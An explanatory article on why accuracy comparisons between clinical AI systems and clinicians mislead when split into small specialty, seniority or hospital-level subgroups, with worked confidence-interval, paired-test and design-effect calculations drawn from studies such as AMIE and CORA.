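# Subgroup results in clinical AI evaluations: why small specialty, seniority and hospital-level groups mislead

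## How AI systems are compared with clinicians, and where the subgroups come from

A clinical AI evaluation measures how often an AI system reaches the right answer on medical cases, usually the right diagnosis, and compares the result with that of clinicians who worked on the same or similar cases. In recent studies the system is mostly a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. The main result is two percentages, one for the AI and one for the clinicians. Many studies then split both figures by subgroup, meaning a set of cases or clinicians that share a trait such as specialty, seniority or hospital level. These splits lead to findings such as that an AI is more accurate than junior doctors but less accurate than senior ones, or that it does well in neurology and badly in oncology.

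Hospitals and regulators can act on such findings when they decide where to use a system and who should use it, but the findings rest on much less data than the headline result. A study with several hundred answers in total may have a dozen in one specialty, and two or three people may represent all senior doctors. Results for groups that small differ widely by chance alone, and the percentages don't show which differences are real.

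### The usual study

Researchers begin with a set of cases, which can be patient records, images, exam questions or vignettes (short written accounts of a patient's history, examination and test results). For each case, they choose a reference standard, which is the diagnosis or answer they treat as correct. The AI system answers all the cases. A panel of clinicians answers them too, often with each clinician answering only some of them. Each side's accuracy is the proportion of its answers that are correct. When a response is a ranked list of diagnoses, top-1 accuracy is the proportion of cases in which the first diagnosis is correct, and top-3 accuracy is the proportion in which any of the first three is correct.

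*Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, October 2025) is a study of this design by a team from Google, Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and several universities. It tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a version of Google's Gemini language model with extra training on medicine but none specifically on eye disease. Five case authors wrote 100 vignettes, each about a single disorder that a general ophthalmologist should recognise. One describes a 51-year-old man without symptoms who has a raised, dark, 4 mm lesion on his left iris, and the correct diagnosis is iris melanoma. Each case author also wrote the reference answers for their own vignettes, and a senior colleague reviewed them, so the reference standard depends on the judgement of one or two people per case.

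AMIE gave one answer per vignette, which it produced by writing a draft, running web searches, critiquing the draft and revising it. The human panel consisted of nine ophthalmologists from four centres in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Three were residents (still in specialist training), three were fellows (in further subspecialty training) and three were consultants (senior specialists). One randomly chosen clinician from each grade answered each vignette, giving 300 clinician answers, or 33 to 34 per person, against 100 from AMIE.

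The clinicians first recorded their diagnoses without AMIE, then read its response and could revise them. The study therefore compares AMIE with unaided clinicians, and the same clinicians with and without AMIE's help, and subgroup claims can be about either comparison.

### Reading the overall result

The AI advantage is AI accuracy minus clinician accuracy, in percentage points, so 80% against 70% is an advantage of 10 points. AMIE's top-1 accuracy was 83.0% and the unaided clinicians' was 83.7% (251 correct answers out of 300), an AI advantage of −0.7 points. On top-3 accuracy, AMIE scored 92.0% and the clinicians 91.3%, so which of them came out ahead depends on the measure.

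A different set of 100 vignettes would have produced somewhat different percentages. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For the unaided clinicians, the interval runs from 79.3% to 87.7%. It is 8.4 percentage points wide even with all 300 answers, and intervals widen as the number of answers falls.

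The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one in the data if no true difference existed. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Sevgi and colleagues scored each response from 3 (correct diagnosis ranked first) down to 0 (correct diagnosis missing from the top three), and comparing AMIE with the unaided clinicians on that score gave p = 0.647. If AMIE and the clinicians were equally good, about 65 in 100 studies like this one would show a gap of that size or larger, so the data give no sign of a difference. They don't prove equality either, because a study too small to detect a sizeable difference also tends to produce a large p-value. This becomes important when the groups are small.

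The clinicians' scores rose significantly when they revised their answers after reading AMIE's response (p = 0.0014). Part of the improvement might have come from taking a second look at the case, since no group of clinicians reconsidered the vignettes without AMIE.

### Subgroups of cases and subgroups of clinicians

Some subgroups divide the cases by specialty, hospital department, disease category or difficulty. Others divide the clinicians by seniority, years in practice or the level of the hospital where they work. Studies often report both kinds in similar tables, but their results mislead for different reasons.

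Case subgroups come from labels given to the cases. Sevgi and colleagues sorted their vignettes into ten subspecialties of eye care, the largest with 17 cases and the smallest with four. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides 2,069 questions among 26 clinical departments, and it weights each question from 1 to 5 for clinical risk. That study compares AI models with one another and has no clinician panel.

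A result for a single case subgroup rests on less data for both the AI and the clinicians. On the four eye tumour vignettes, AMIE gave four answers and the clinicians gave twelve, all about the same four patients. Recruiting ten more ophthalmologists would add answers but no patients. If one of the vignettes is unusually hard or badly written, it still makes up a quarter of the study's evidence on eye tumours.

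Dividing clinicians into subgroups reduces the number of people in each group, but not necessarily the number of cases. Each grade in the AMIE panel answered all 100 vignettes, so residents, fellows and consultants are all compared with the same AMIE score of 83.0%. A thousand more vignettes would measure the panel's three consultants very precisely but add no information about any other consultant. Adding cases helps when a case subgroup is too small, but a small clinician subgroup needs more clinicians, and a study can have enough of one and too few of the other.

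A "specialty" subgroup can be defined by the case or by the doctor. Sevgi and colleagues write in their methods that they analysed subgroups by the raters' subspecialty, but their results are grouped by the subspecialty of the vignette. For example, the clinicians' 53.3% in refractive surgery is 8 correct answers out of 15, from five vignettes with three answers each. It therefore measures how well ophthalmologists in general handle refractive surgery cases, not how well refractive surgeons perform.

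Seniority is similarly ambiguous. The three consultants had 8 to 20 years of clinical experience and the fellows had 7 to 10, so the ranges overlap. Splitting the same nine people by years in practice instead of grade could produce different groups, and possibly a different finding.

A larger panel helps, but less than readers might expect from its total size. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called CORA with 46 physicians from 21 countries. CORA retrieves passages from dermatology guidelines and a textbook and answers with citations. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone and then again after seeing CORA's answer and sources. Across the 736 pairs of answers, mean accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

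Three of the 46 were residents. Of the 43 who had finished residency, 20 had at least ten years of experience since then, 13 had four to nine years, eight had one to three years, and two had less than one year. Chanda and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent at every level of training and experience, but for the group with less than one year, that claim rests on two people and 32 answers. Newer models have overtaken both the Gemini 1.5 model behind AMIE and the Llama-4 Scout model that wrote CORA's answers in this experiment, but the statistical problem comes from the number of cases and clinicians, whichever model is used.

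### Hospital levels

Of the common traits, hospital level is the least familiar to readers in countries that don't officially rank their hospitals. China has one of the clearest systems. *How to promote orderly access to medical care* (Li, Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes its three levels. First-level (primary) hospitals have 20 to 99 beds and provide preventive care, basic treatment and rehabilitation to communities of up to 100,000 people. Second-level (secondary) hospitals have 100 to 499 beds, serve several communities and treat inpatients with most diseases. Third-level (tertiary) hospitals have 500 beds or more, take complex cases from a wide area, and also teach and do research.

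China's three hospital levels differ widely in their numbers of hospitals and patients. The country had 38,710 hospitals at the end of 2024, according to the National Health Commission's statistical bulletin on health, *2024年我国卫生健康事业发展统计公报* (2025). Of these, 4,111 were tertiary, including 1,876 with the top grade, grade A; 12,294 were secondary, 13,287 were primary and 9,018 had no rating. Tertiary hospitals made up about 11% of all hospitals but took in about 63% of hospital admissions, 161 million out of 255 million. A study that recruits only from grade A tertiary hospitals draws its doctors from about 5% of hospitals. One that recruits equal numbers from each of the three levels matches neither the mix of hospitals nor the mix of patients, and it leaves out the unrated hospitals, which are nearly a quarter of the total.

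Chinese regulations also tie hospital level to seniority. *Differential effect of China's Zero Markup Drug Policy on provider-induced demand* reports that every department of a secondary hospital must have at least one physician of attending rank or above, while every department of a tertiary hospital must have at least one of the higher associate rank or above. A gap between tertiary and secondary doctors can therefore be partly a gap between senior and junior doctors. It can also reflect differences in case difficulty if the cases come from the hospitals' own records.

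### How fast the cells empty

A hospital may want to know how an AI compares with senior cardiologists in top-tier hospitals rather than with doctors in general, which requires combining traits. A group of cases or clinicians that share several traits is called a cell. Each added trait multiplies the number of cells, while the number of answers stays the same.

Splitting the 300 clinician answers in the AMIE panel by ten subspecialties and three grades gives 30 cells, with an average of 10 answers each. Sevgi and colleagues did not divide their panel by hospital level. If they had recruited across three levels, there would have been 90 cells with an average of 3.3 answers each. Because the subspecialties differ in size, the smallest cells would have held even fewer.

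| Subspecialty | Cases (one AMIE answer each) | Clinician answers | Answers per grade | Average per cell with three hospital levels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatrics and strabismus | 17 | 51 | 17 | 5.7 |
| Neuro-ophthalmology | 14 | 42 | 14 | 4.7 |
| Cornea | 14 | 42 | 14 | 4.7 |
| Retina | 12 | 36 | 12 | 4.0 |
| Glaucoma | 11 | 33 | 11 | 3.7 |
| Oculoplastics | 9 | 27 | 9 | 3.0 |
| Uveitis | 9 | 27 | 9 | 3.0 |
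| Lens and cataract | 5 | 15 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Refractive surgery | 5 | 15 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Ocular oncology | 4 | 12 | 4 | 1.3 |
| All | 100 | 300 | 100 | 3.3 |

With three answers in a cell, accuracy can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and one changed answer moves it by 33 points. Even if each of the 300 answers were equally likely to fall in any of the 90 cells, about 14 cells would hold one answer or none. The number of clinicians is an even tighter limit. Three grades and three hospital levels give nine combinations, so nine ophthalmologists spread evenly would put one person in each, and a result for "consultants in secondary hospitals" would describe one consultant. To put 30 answers in every cell, the study would need 2,700 answers, nine times as many as it collected.

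Large studies also end up with small groups after another split or two. The 2,069 questions that Wang and colleagues wrote come to about 80 per department, a respectable number, but splitting them again by the five risk weights makes 130 cells with about 16 questions each. Wang and colleagues interpret the uneven scores across risk weights within single departments as a sign that models struggle with moderately complex tasks, but with so few questions in a cell, some unevenness would appear anyway. In the CORA panel, physicians with under a year's experience gave 32 answers, which would be four per disease category if spread evenly over the eight categories in the question set.

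In the same paper, Chanda and colleagues measured how much CORA's retrieval of source passages changed five language models' accuracy in each disease category. On 437 questions drawn from recent case reports, accuracy rose in nearly every category. It fell only in the two smallest, which had 21 and 23 questions, and these declines were not consistent across models. If retrieval really worked poorly for those diseases, several models should have declined, so chance is the likelier explanation.

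## How uncertain the accuracy of one small subgroup is

CORA's two smallest disease categories have 21 and 23 questions. A short calculation shows how far chance alone can move the accuracy on so few questions. It applies to any subgroup accuracy, whether an AI system or clinicians gave the answers.

### The standard error

Suppose that an AI would answer a proportion p of all cases of some kind correctly, and that a study tests it on n of them. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that the average score is p. A right answer lies 1 − p above this average and a wrong answer lies p below it. The average squared distance from p, which statisticians call the variance, is therefore

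p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the answers are independent of one another, their variances add up, and the total of n scores has a variance of n × p(1 − p). Accuracy is this total divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². The variance of the accuracy is p(1 − p)/n, and its square root is the standard error (SE):

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the accuracy measured in one study and the true accuracy. It falls with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 points with 100 cases, 8 points with 25 and 20 points with four. With 21 questions, as in the smallest CORA category, it is 8.7 points, so a system whose true accuracy is 80% could easily score near 71% or 89%.

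The formula understates the uncertainty when several answers come from one clinician or concern one patient, because such answers resemble each other.

### The Wald interval

If results follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The textbook confidence interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval, therefore extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed accuracy p̂:

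p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The true accuracy is unknown, so the formula uses the observed accuracy instead. This does little harm with many cases but can badly distort the interval with few. Four correct answers out of five give an interval from 44.9% to 115.1%, which includes impossible accuracies above 100%. The problem is worse with a perfect score, because p̂(1 − p̂) is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, however few cases there were.

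An interval's coverage is the share of repeated studies in which it contains the true value, and it can fall short of the intended 95%. For an AI with a true accuracy of 80% and a subgroup of 10 cases, the Wald interval's exact coverage is 88.6%. Most of the shortfall comes from perfect scores, which occur in 10.7% of studies and reduce the interval to a single point at 100%, excluding the true 80%. With a true accuracy of 90%, perfect scores occur in 34.9% of studies and coverage falls to 65.0%.

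The Wald interval's coverage doesn't improve steadily as the number of cases grows. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that for a true proportion of 20%, coverage is 94.6% with 30 cases but only 92.8% with 98. The same figures apply to a true proportion of 80%, since right and wrong answers swap places. Many textbooks allow the Wald interval when the expected numbers of right and wrong answers are both at least five or ten. But with 40 cases and a true proportion of 50%, both expected numbers are 20 and coverage is still only 91.9%.

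*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, September 2026) reports a similar shortfall in small patient groups, based on 1,000 simulated datasets for each of several subgroup sizes. Wald intervals contained the true value 91.4% of the time with 10 patients, 92.9% with 25 and 94.5% with 50. These intervals were for an index that combines the disagreement between two prediction models with the subgroup's death rate, so the figures don't carry over directly to diagnostic accuracy. Coverage for a plain accuracy close to 100% can be much worse, as the exact calculation shows.

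*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals of this kind for language-model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the normal curve when samples are large. Almost every specialty subgroup in a clinical AI study is below that size.

### The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals

The Wilson interval avoids putting the observed accuracy into the standard error. It consists of all the true accuracies that are compatible with the result. A candidate value belongs in the interval if the observed accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, with the standard error calculated from the candidate itself. Take ten correct answers out of ten. If the true accuracy were 80%, the standard error would be 12.6 points, and the observed 100% would lie 1.6 standard errors away, so 80% stays in. If the true accuracy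 were 70%, the distance would be 2.1 standard errors, so 70% drops out. Solving for the boundary gives, with z = 1.96,

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This interval is centred on the accuracy the study would have found with about four extra cases, half of them right and half wrong. The centre is therefore closer to 50% than the observed accuracy is, and the limits never go below 0% or above 100%.

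The Clopper-Pearson interval drops the normal curve altogether and uses the exact probabilities of the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of correct answers. If x of n answers were correct, and X stands for the number correct in a repeat of the study, the lower limit L and the upper limit U are the solutions of

P(X ≥ x, if the true accuracy is L) = 0.025
P(X ≤ x, if the true accuracy is U) = 0.025

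The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval has at least 95% coverage whatever the true accuracy, but this guarantee makes it wide. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often well above 95%, and they advise against it unless a study needs a guaranteed minimum.

The table gives all three intervals for an observed accuracy of 80%.

| Cases | Correct | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Width of Wilson interval |
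|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 44.9–115.1% | 37.6–96.4% | 28.4–99.5% | 58.8 points |
| 10 | 8 | 55.2–104.8% | 49.0–94.3% | 44.4–97.5% | 45.3 points |
| 30 | 24 | 65.7–94.3% | 62.7–90.5% | 61.4–92.3% | 27.8 points |
| 100 | 80 | 72.2–87.8% | 71.1–86.7% | 70.8–87.3% | 15.5 points |
| 300 | 240 | 75.5–84.5% | 75.1–84.1% | 75.0–84.4% | 9.0 points |

The choice of interval method hardly matters with 300 cases. With 10 cases, even the Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%, so the AI could be wrong about half the time or nearly always right.

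For 40 cases or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval, which is Bayesian. For more than 40, they suggest the Agresti-Coull interval, which simplifies Wilson's. In its usual 95% form, it adds two right and two wrong answers to the data and then applies the Wald formula.

The Wilson interval is less reliable when the true accuracy is very close to 100%. For 13 correct out of 14, its upper limit is 98.7%. If the true accuracy were 98.8%, the interval would miss it in every 14-case study with at least one error. About 16% of studies would contain an error, so coverage would be 84%. The Clopper-Pearson interval is safer for a system that is almost perfect.

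*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) is a free toolbox for evaluating medical imaging models. It computes a Wilson interval for the accuracy in each subgroup and lets the user exclude subgroups below a chosen size.

### AMIE's perfect scores

AMIE named the correct diagnosis first in all 14 neuro-ophthalmology vignettes and all 14 cornea vignettes. For each specialty, Sevgi and colleagues report an accuracy of 100% with a 95% confidence interval of 100% to 100%. Taken literally, that interval would mean that 14 cases left no uncertainty about AMIE's accuracy in the specialty.

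The interval comes from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. A computer draws 14 answers at random from the 14 in the study, putting each one back before the next draw, so some answers can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the accuracy of this sample and repeats the process, usually a thousand times or more. In the simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, the interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

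Resampling can only repeat answers that the study already contains. If all 14 answers are correct, every resample has an accuracy of 100%, so the interval has zero width however many resamples are run. With one error among the 14, the percentile bootstrap gives an interval from 78.6% to 100%.

A run of 14 correct answers is not strong evidence of perfection. An AI with a true accuracy of 90% would produce one in 23% of studies, and an AI with a true accuracy of 85% in 10%. The other methods give a sensible lower limit:

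- Wilson: 14/(14 + 1.96²) = 78.5%
- Clopper-Pearson: the accuracy L for which L¹⁴ = 0.025, which is 76.8%
- Jeffreys, from the table that Brown and colleagues printed: 83.8%

The three limits differ by up to seven percentage points, but all are consistent with an AI that misses one diagnosis in seven. The clinicians were 92.9% accurate on the neuro-ophthalmology vignettes before they saw AMIE's answers, which is well inside the range that remains possible for AMIE.

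The AMIE intervals seem to have another fault, which affects the imperfect scores too. The calculation probably counted each AMIE answer three times, once for each clinician who saw the vignette. A resample of four eye tumour cases can only have an accuracy of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, yet Sevgi and colleagues give a lower limit of 16.7%, or 2 out of 12, for AMIE's top-3 accuracy on these cases. AMIE's overall interval, 78.7% to 87.0%, also fits 300 answers better than the 100 that AMIE gave. The Wilson interval for 83 correct out of 100 is 74.5% to 89.1%. Counting 14 correct answers out of 14 as 42 out of 42 would raise the Wilson lower limit from 78.5% to 91.6% without adding any patients.

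Sevgi and colleagues name ocular oncology as an example of AMIE's "blind spots" because its top-1 accuracy there was 50%, or two correct answers out of four. The Wilson interval for that result runs from 15.0% to 85.0%, which includes AMIE's overall accuracy of 83.0%, so the four cases can't show that AMIE is worse at eye tumours than at other eye diseases.

Other work has found the same weakness in the bootstrap. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), which compares how models treat different social groups, reports that bootstrap intervals match Wald intervals in moderate to large subgroups. In small ones, bootstrap intervals are typically off-centre and too narrow, as Wald intervals are. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of 10 to 250 with true proportions from 50% to 95% and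 found that the Wald interval and the basic percentile bootstrap were the least accurate methods.

Anglin proposes repairing the bootstrap by adding one or two invented right answers and the same number of invented wrong answers to the data before resampling. For 14 correct out of 14, adding one of each gives a lower limit of 81.3%, and adding two of each gives 72.2%. The interval no longer collapses to a single point, but with so few cases it depends heavily on how many answers the analyst invents. For a plain accuracy, the Wilson formula is simpler and needs no resampling. The repaired bootstrap is more useful for measures that have no such formula, such as the F1 score, which combines two proportions.

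### Intervals for physicians in MedEvalArena

MedEvalArena is a medical benchmark in which six language models write exam questions, check one another's questions and then answer all of them. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had five physicians answer 90 of its 300 questions. On the 30 questions that only one physician answered, 22 answers were correct (73.3%), and the paper gives a Wilson interval of 55.6% to 85.8%. That interval is 30 points wide, even though 30 questions is twice the number of cases AMIE had in neuro-ophthalmology.

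Accuracy was 91.7% (Wilson interval 81.9% to 96.4%) on the 60 questions that two physicians answered, with a third settling disagreements. Part of the 18-point gap between these questions and those that only one physician answered probably comes from the third physician's opinion.

Physician accuracy on all 90 questions was 85.6%. For this figure, the paper uses a Wald-type interval of 79.4% to 91.7%, corrected for sampling the 90 questions from a fixed pool of 300. That interval describes how the same physicians would do on the rest of the pool. The correction doesn't apply to a claim about medical questions in general, and the Wilson interval without it is wider, at 76.8% to 91.4%.

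The same paper also contains a bootstrap interval of 100% to 100%. When the researchers kept only the 79 questions that every judging model had given the top score for accuracy, one model answered all of them correctly. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson lower limits for 79 out of 79 are both 95.4%. The zero-width interval is less misleading here than in AMIE's case, because 79 correct answers without an error are much better evidence than 14.

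Six models answered the same six rheumatology questions, and all 36 answers were correct. The Wilson lower limit for accuracy is 90.4% if the answers are treated as 36 independent observations, but 61.0% if the sample size is taken to be the six questions. Prem and colleagues advise caution with specialties this small.

### The gap between the AI and the clinicians

Subgroup claims are usually about the AI advantage, which is the difference between two uncertain numbers. If the AI and the clinicians answered separate sets of cases, the variances of the two accuracies add up:

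SE of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and n₁ are the AI's accuracy and number of answers, and p₂ and n₂ are the clinicians'. When both sides have a true accuracy of 80% and 30 answers each, 1.96 standard errors come to 20 points, so chance alone could easily give either side a 10-point lead. That figure of 20 points falls to 11 with 100 answers each and to 6 with 300.

The Wald interval for the difference is the observed difference plus or minus this margin, and it is unreliable in the same situations as the Wald interval for one accuracy. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, found that with 10 cases per group its coverage is mostly 92% to 94%, and lower when either group's accuracy is above 95%. Its coverage generally gets close to 95% only once each group has 100 cases.

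They also tested an interval by the statistician Robert Newcombe, which is built from the Wilson limits of the two accuracies. If these limits are l₁ and u₁ for the AI and l₂ and u₂ for the clinicians, and d is the observed difference, Newcombe's limits are

lower limit = d − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)
upper limit = d + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

Fagerland and colleagues found the interval's coverage generally good even with 10 cases per group, except when both accuracies are close to 0% or 100%. At those extremes, they consider the coverage acceptable with about 40 or more cases per group.

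AMIE's neuro-ophthalmology result shows how much the choice of interval matters. AMIE got 14 of 14 answers right and the unaided clinicians got 39 of 42, a 7.1-point advantage for AMIE. The Wald interval, from −0.6 to 14.9 points, would nearly rule out AMIE being worse than the clinicians. It is too narrow because AMIE's perfect score contributes nothing to the standard error, as if its accuracy were known exactly. Newcombe's interval runs from −14.9 to 19.0 points, so AMIE could be far better or far worse than the clinicians.

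### When both sides answer the same cases

Both calculations treat AMIE's answers and the clinicians' answers as unrelated, although they concern the same 14 vignettes. A paired analysis, which compares the AI's and the clinician's answers to each case, would make better use of the data. Only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong help to show which is better.

McNemar's test compares the AI and the clinician using only the cases where exactly one of them was right. If the two were equally accurate, each of these cases would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one in the data.

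Take a specialty with 12 invented cases, each answered once by the AI and once by a clinician:

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| AI wrong | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 12 |

The AI's accuracy is 83.3% and the clinician's is 58.3%, but this 25-point difference comes from only three disagreements, all of which favour the AI. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either side, the chance that all three would favour the AI would be 1 in 8, and the chance that all three would favour the same side would be 1 in 4. A paper could easily present the difference as a clear win, even though p = 0.25.

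Three disagreements are too few for a significant result, because p is 0.25 even if all three go the same way. Five that all go the same way give p = 0.0625, and six give p = 0.031. The AI and the clinician would therefore have to disagree on at least half the cases in a 12-case specialty for the result to be significant. Adding 100 easy cases that both answer correctly would leave p at 0.25 and shrink the AI's advantage to 2.7 percentage points.

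The paired difference has its own interval. If f is the number of cases that only the AI got right and g the number that only the clinician got right, the difference is (f − g)/n and its standard error is

√(f + g − (f − g)²/n) / n

In the example, the standard error is 12.5 points, and the paired Wald interval runs from 0.5 to 49.5 points. The interval excludes zero, so the AI advantage wrongly looks significant. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, tested ten methods for paired data on 9,100 combinations of sample size and true values, with 10 to 100 pairs. The paired Wald interval had an average coverage of only 85.4%, compared with 96.7% for a version of Newcombe's own interval that adjusts for the correlation between the two sets of answers.

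For the 12 cases, Newcombe's paired interval runs from −5.2 to 50.5 points. The interval includes zero, so, as with McNemar's test, equal accuracy can't be ruled out. Ignoring the pairing would give a wider interval, from −10.9 to 54.0 points.

The paired Wald interval also has zero width when there are no disagreements. If the AI and the clinician both answer all 54 cases correctly, the Wald interval runs from 0 to 0, while Newcombe's runs from −6.6 to 6.6 points.

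A comparison of 90 cases can depend on very few of them. Prem and colleagues compared physicians' answers to 90 questions with the combined answer of six models, which they counted as correct when at least three of the models were right. The models got 85 right and the physicians 77, a difference of 8.9 percentage points (McNemar's test, p = 0.08). The paper doesn't list the disagreements, but the totals and the p-value fit only one split, with 12 questions that only the models got right and four that only the physicians got right. On the other 74, both sides were right or both were wrong, so the evidence about which side is better comes from only 16 questions.

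AMIE's 14 neuro-ophthalmology vignettes contain even fewer disagreements. AMIE made no errors on them, so the only disagreements are the three mistakes clinicians made in 42 answers. If a paired test used one clinician's answer per vignette and happened to include all three mistakes, the split would be three to zero, as in the 12-case example, and p would again be 0.25.

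## Why a few clinicians say little about their grade

AMIE's confidence intervals describe how much its accuracy could change with a different set of cases, but a result for a grade of doctor could also change with a different set of doctors. Before seeing AMIE's answers, the residents in the eye study named the correct diagnosis first in 90.0% of vignettes, the fellows in 78.0% and the consultants in 83.0%. Sevgi and colleagues suggest that residents did well because they practise general ophthalmology and are closer to their exams, while fellows and consultants often work in narrower fields. That may be true of eye doctors in general, but each percentage comes from three people, so one strong resident or one weak fellow could have produced the same order.

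A claim about "senior physicians" covers thousands of doctors who took no part in the study. The participants are a sample of senior physicians, just as the vignettes are a sample of possible cases. The uncertainty in the claim therefore depends on the number of doctors as well as the number of answers, and in a small panel the number of doctors matters most.

### Three consultants who score 70%, 80% and 90%

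Suppose that three consultants answer a long series of cases and score 70%, 80% and 90%, a mean of 80%. To estimate how far the mean of all consultants could lie from 80%, treat each consultant's score as one observation. The standard deviation of the three scores, which measures how far they typically lie from their mean, is

√(((−10)² + 0² + 10²)/2) = 10 points

and the standard error of the mean is 10/√3 = 5.8 points.

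In a large sample, the 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors to each side. Three scores give only a rough idea of how much consultants vary, so statisticians replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution, which is 4.30 for three observations. The interval extends 4.30 × 5.8 = 24.8 points to each side of 80%, from 55.2% to 104.8%. The method gives an impossible upper limit because it assumes a normal curve with no ceiling at 100%, but three scores do leave about that much uncertainty.

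If each of the three consultants had answered 100 cases, and 240 of the 300 answers had been right, a pooled analysis would give a Wilson interval of 75.1% to 84.1%. This interval is a reasonable estimate of how the same three consultants would do on more cases of the same kind, but it is far too narrow for consultants in general.

The next table shows the margin for panels of different sizes, assuming that the clinicians' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

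| Clinicians in the grade | t multiplier | Margin on each side of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 89.8 points |
| 3 | 4.30 | 24.8 points |
| 4 | 3.18 | 15.9 points |
| 5 | 2.78 | 12.4 points |
| 10 | 2.26 | 7.2 points |
| 20 | 2.09 | 4.7 points |
| 50 | 2.01 | 2.8 points |

Adding a fourth clinician to a panel of three cuts the margin by more than a third. Three scores can also fall close together by luck, so close agreement among three people is weak evidence that their whole grade performs alike. If the consultants had scored 79%, 80% and 81%, the margin would be only 2.5 points, but the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three observations runs from about half the observed value to about six times it.

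### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Answers from the same clinician resemble each other because a strong clinician tends to be right and a weak one tends to be wrong. Statisticians call this clustering, and they measure it with the intraclass correlation, ρ. This is the share of the total variance in the answers that comes from differences between clinicians. For answers scored right or wrong, with an average accuracy of p, the total variance is p(1 − p). If the clinicians' true accuracies have a standard deviation of s, then

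ρ = s² / (p(1 − p))

At an accuracy of 80%, an intraclass correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a standard deviation between clinicians of √(0.05 × 0.16), or 8.9 percentage points. Even with a correlation this close to zero, clinicians' accuracy therefore typically differs from the average by about nine points.

The average of m answers from one clinician has two sources of variance. The clinician's own ability contributes ρ × p(1 − p), however many answers there are. Chance in the individual answers contributes (1 − ρ) × p(1 − p)/m, which falls as m grows. Their sum is

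p(1 − p)/m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Without clustering, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Clustering multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would give the same information.

If three consultants each give 33 answers and the intraclass correlation (ρ) is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 32 × 0.05 = 2.6, and the effective sample size is 99/2.6, or about 38. As the number of answers per clinician grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of clinicians divided by ρ, so three consultants can never provide the equivalent of more than 3/0.05 = 60 independent answers.

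| Panel | Total answers | Effective answers, ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 clinicians, 33 answers each | 99 | 75 | 38 | 13 |
| 3 clinicians, 1,000 answers each | 3,000 | 273 | 59 | 15 |
| 33 clinicians, 3 answers each | 99 | 97 | 90 | 71 |

Researchers use the same formula for trials that assign whole school classes or medical practices to a treatment. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most intraclass correlations fall between 0.00 and 0.20, though they vary widely. At 0.20, 3,000 answers from three clinicians give about as much information as 15 independent answers. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which all members of a cluster are identical and measuring more than one of them has no advantage.

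Correcting for the design effect alone still understates the uncertainty for a panel of three. With 38 effective answers and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points, so the margin of error is 12.7 points (1.96 standard errors). This assumes the intraclass correlation is known. If researchers have to estimate it from the same three consultants, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 4.30, and the margin rises to about 28 points.

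### Differences between grades in the eye study

AMIE's panel shows how clustering can change a finding about seniority. After reading AMIE's response, consultants revised their list of diagnoses in 26 of 100 vignettes, residents in 28 and fellows in 43. Sevgi and colleagues report a significant difference between the grades (p = 0.019), using a chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if all grades revised equally often. Treating the three totals as 300 independent decisions gives the same p-value.

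But the nine clinicians differed greatly as individuals. One revised the diagnoses in only two cases (6% of those they saw) and another in 18 (55%). An analysis of variance with one number per clinician would compare the differences between grades with the differences between colleagues of the same grade. The other seven clinicians' individual counts aren't in the paper, but given the grade totals and the two extremes, the p-value from this analysis can't be lower than about 0.22. The fellows may have revised more often because of their grade, or because the panel happened to include one or two fellows who change their minds easily.

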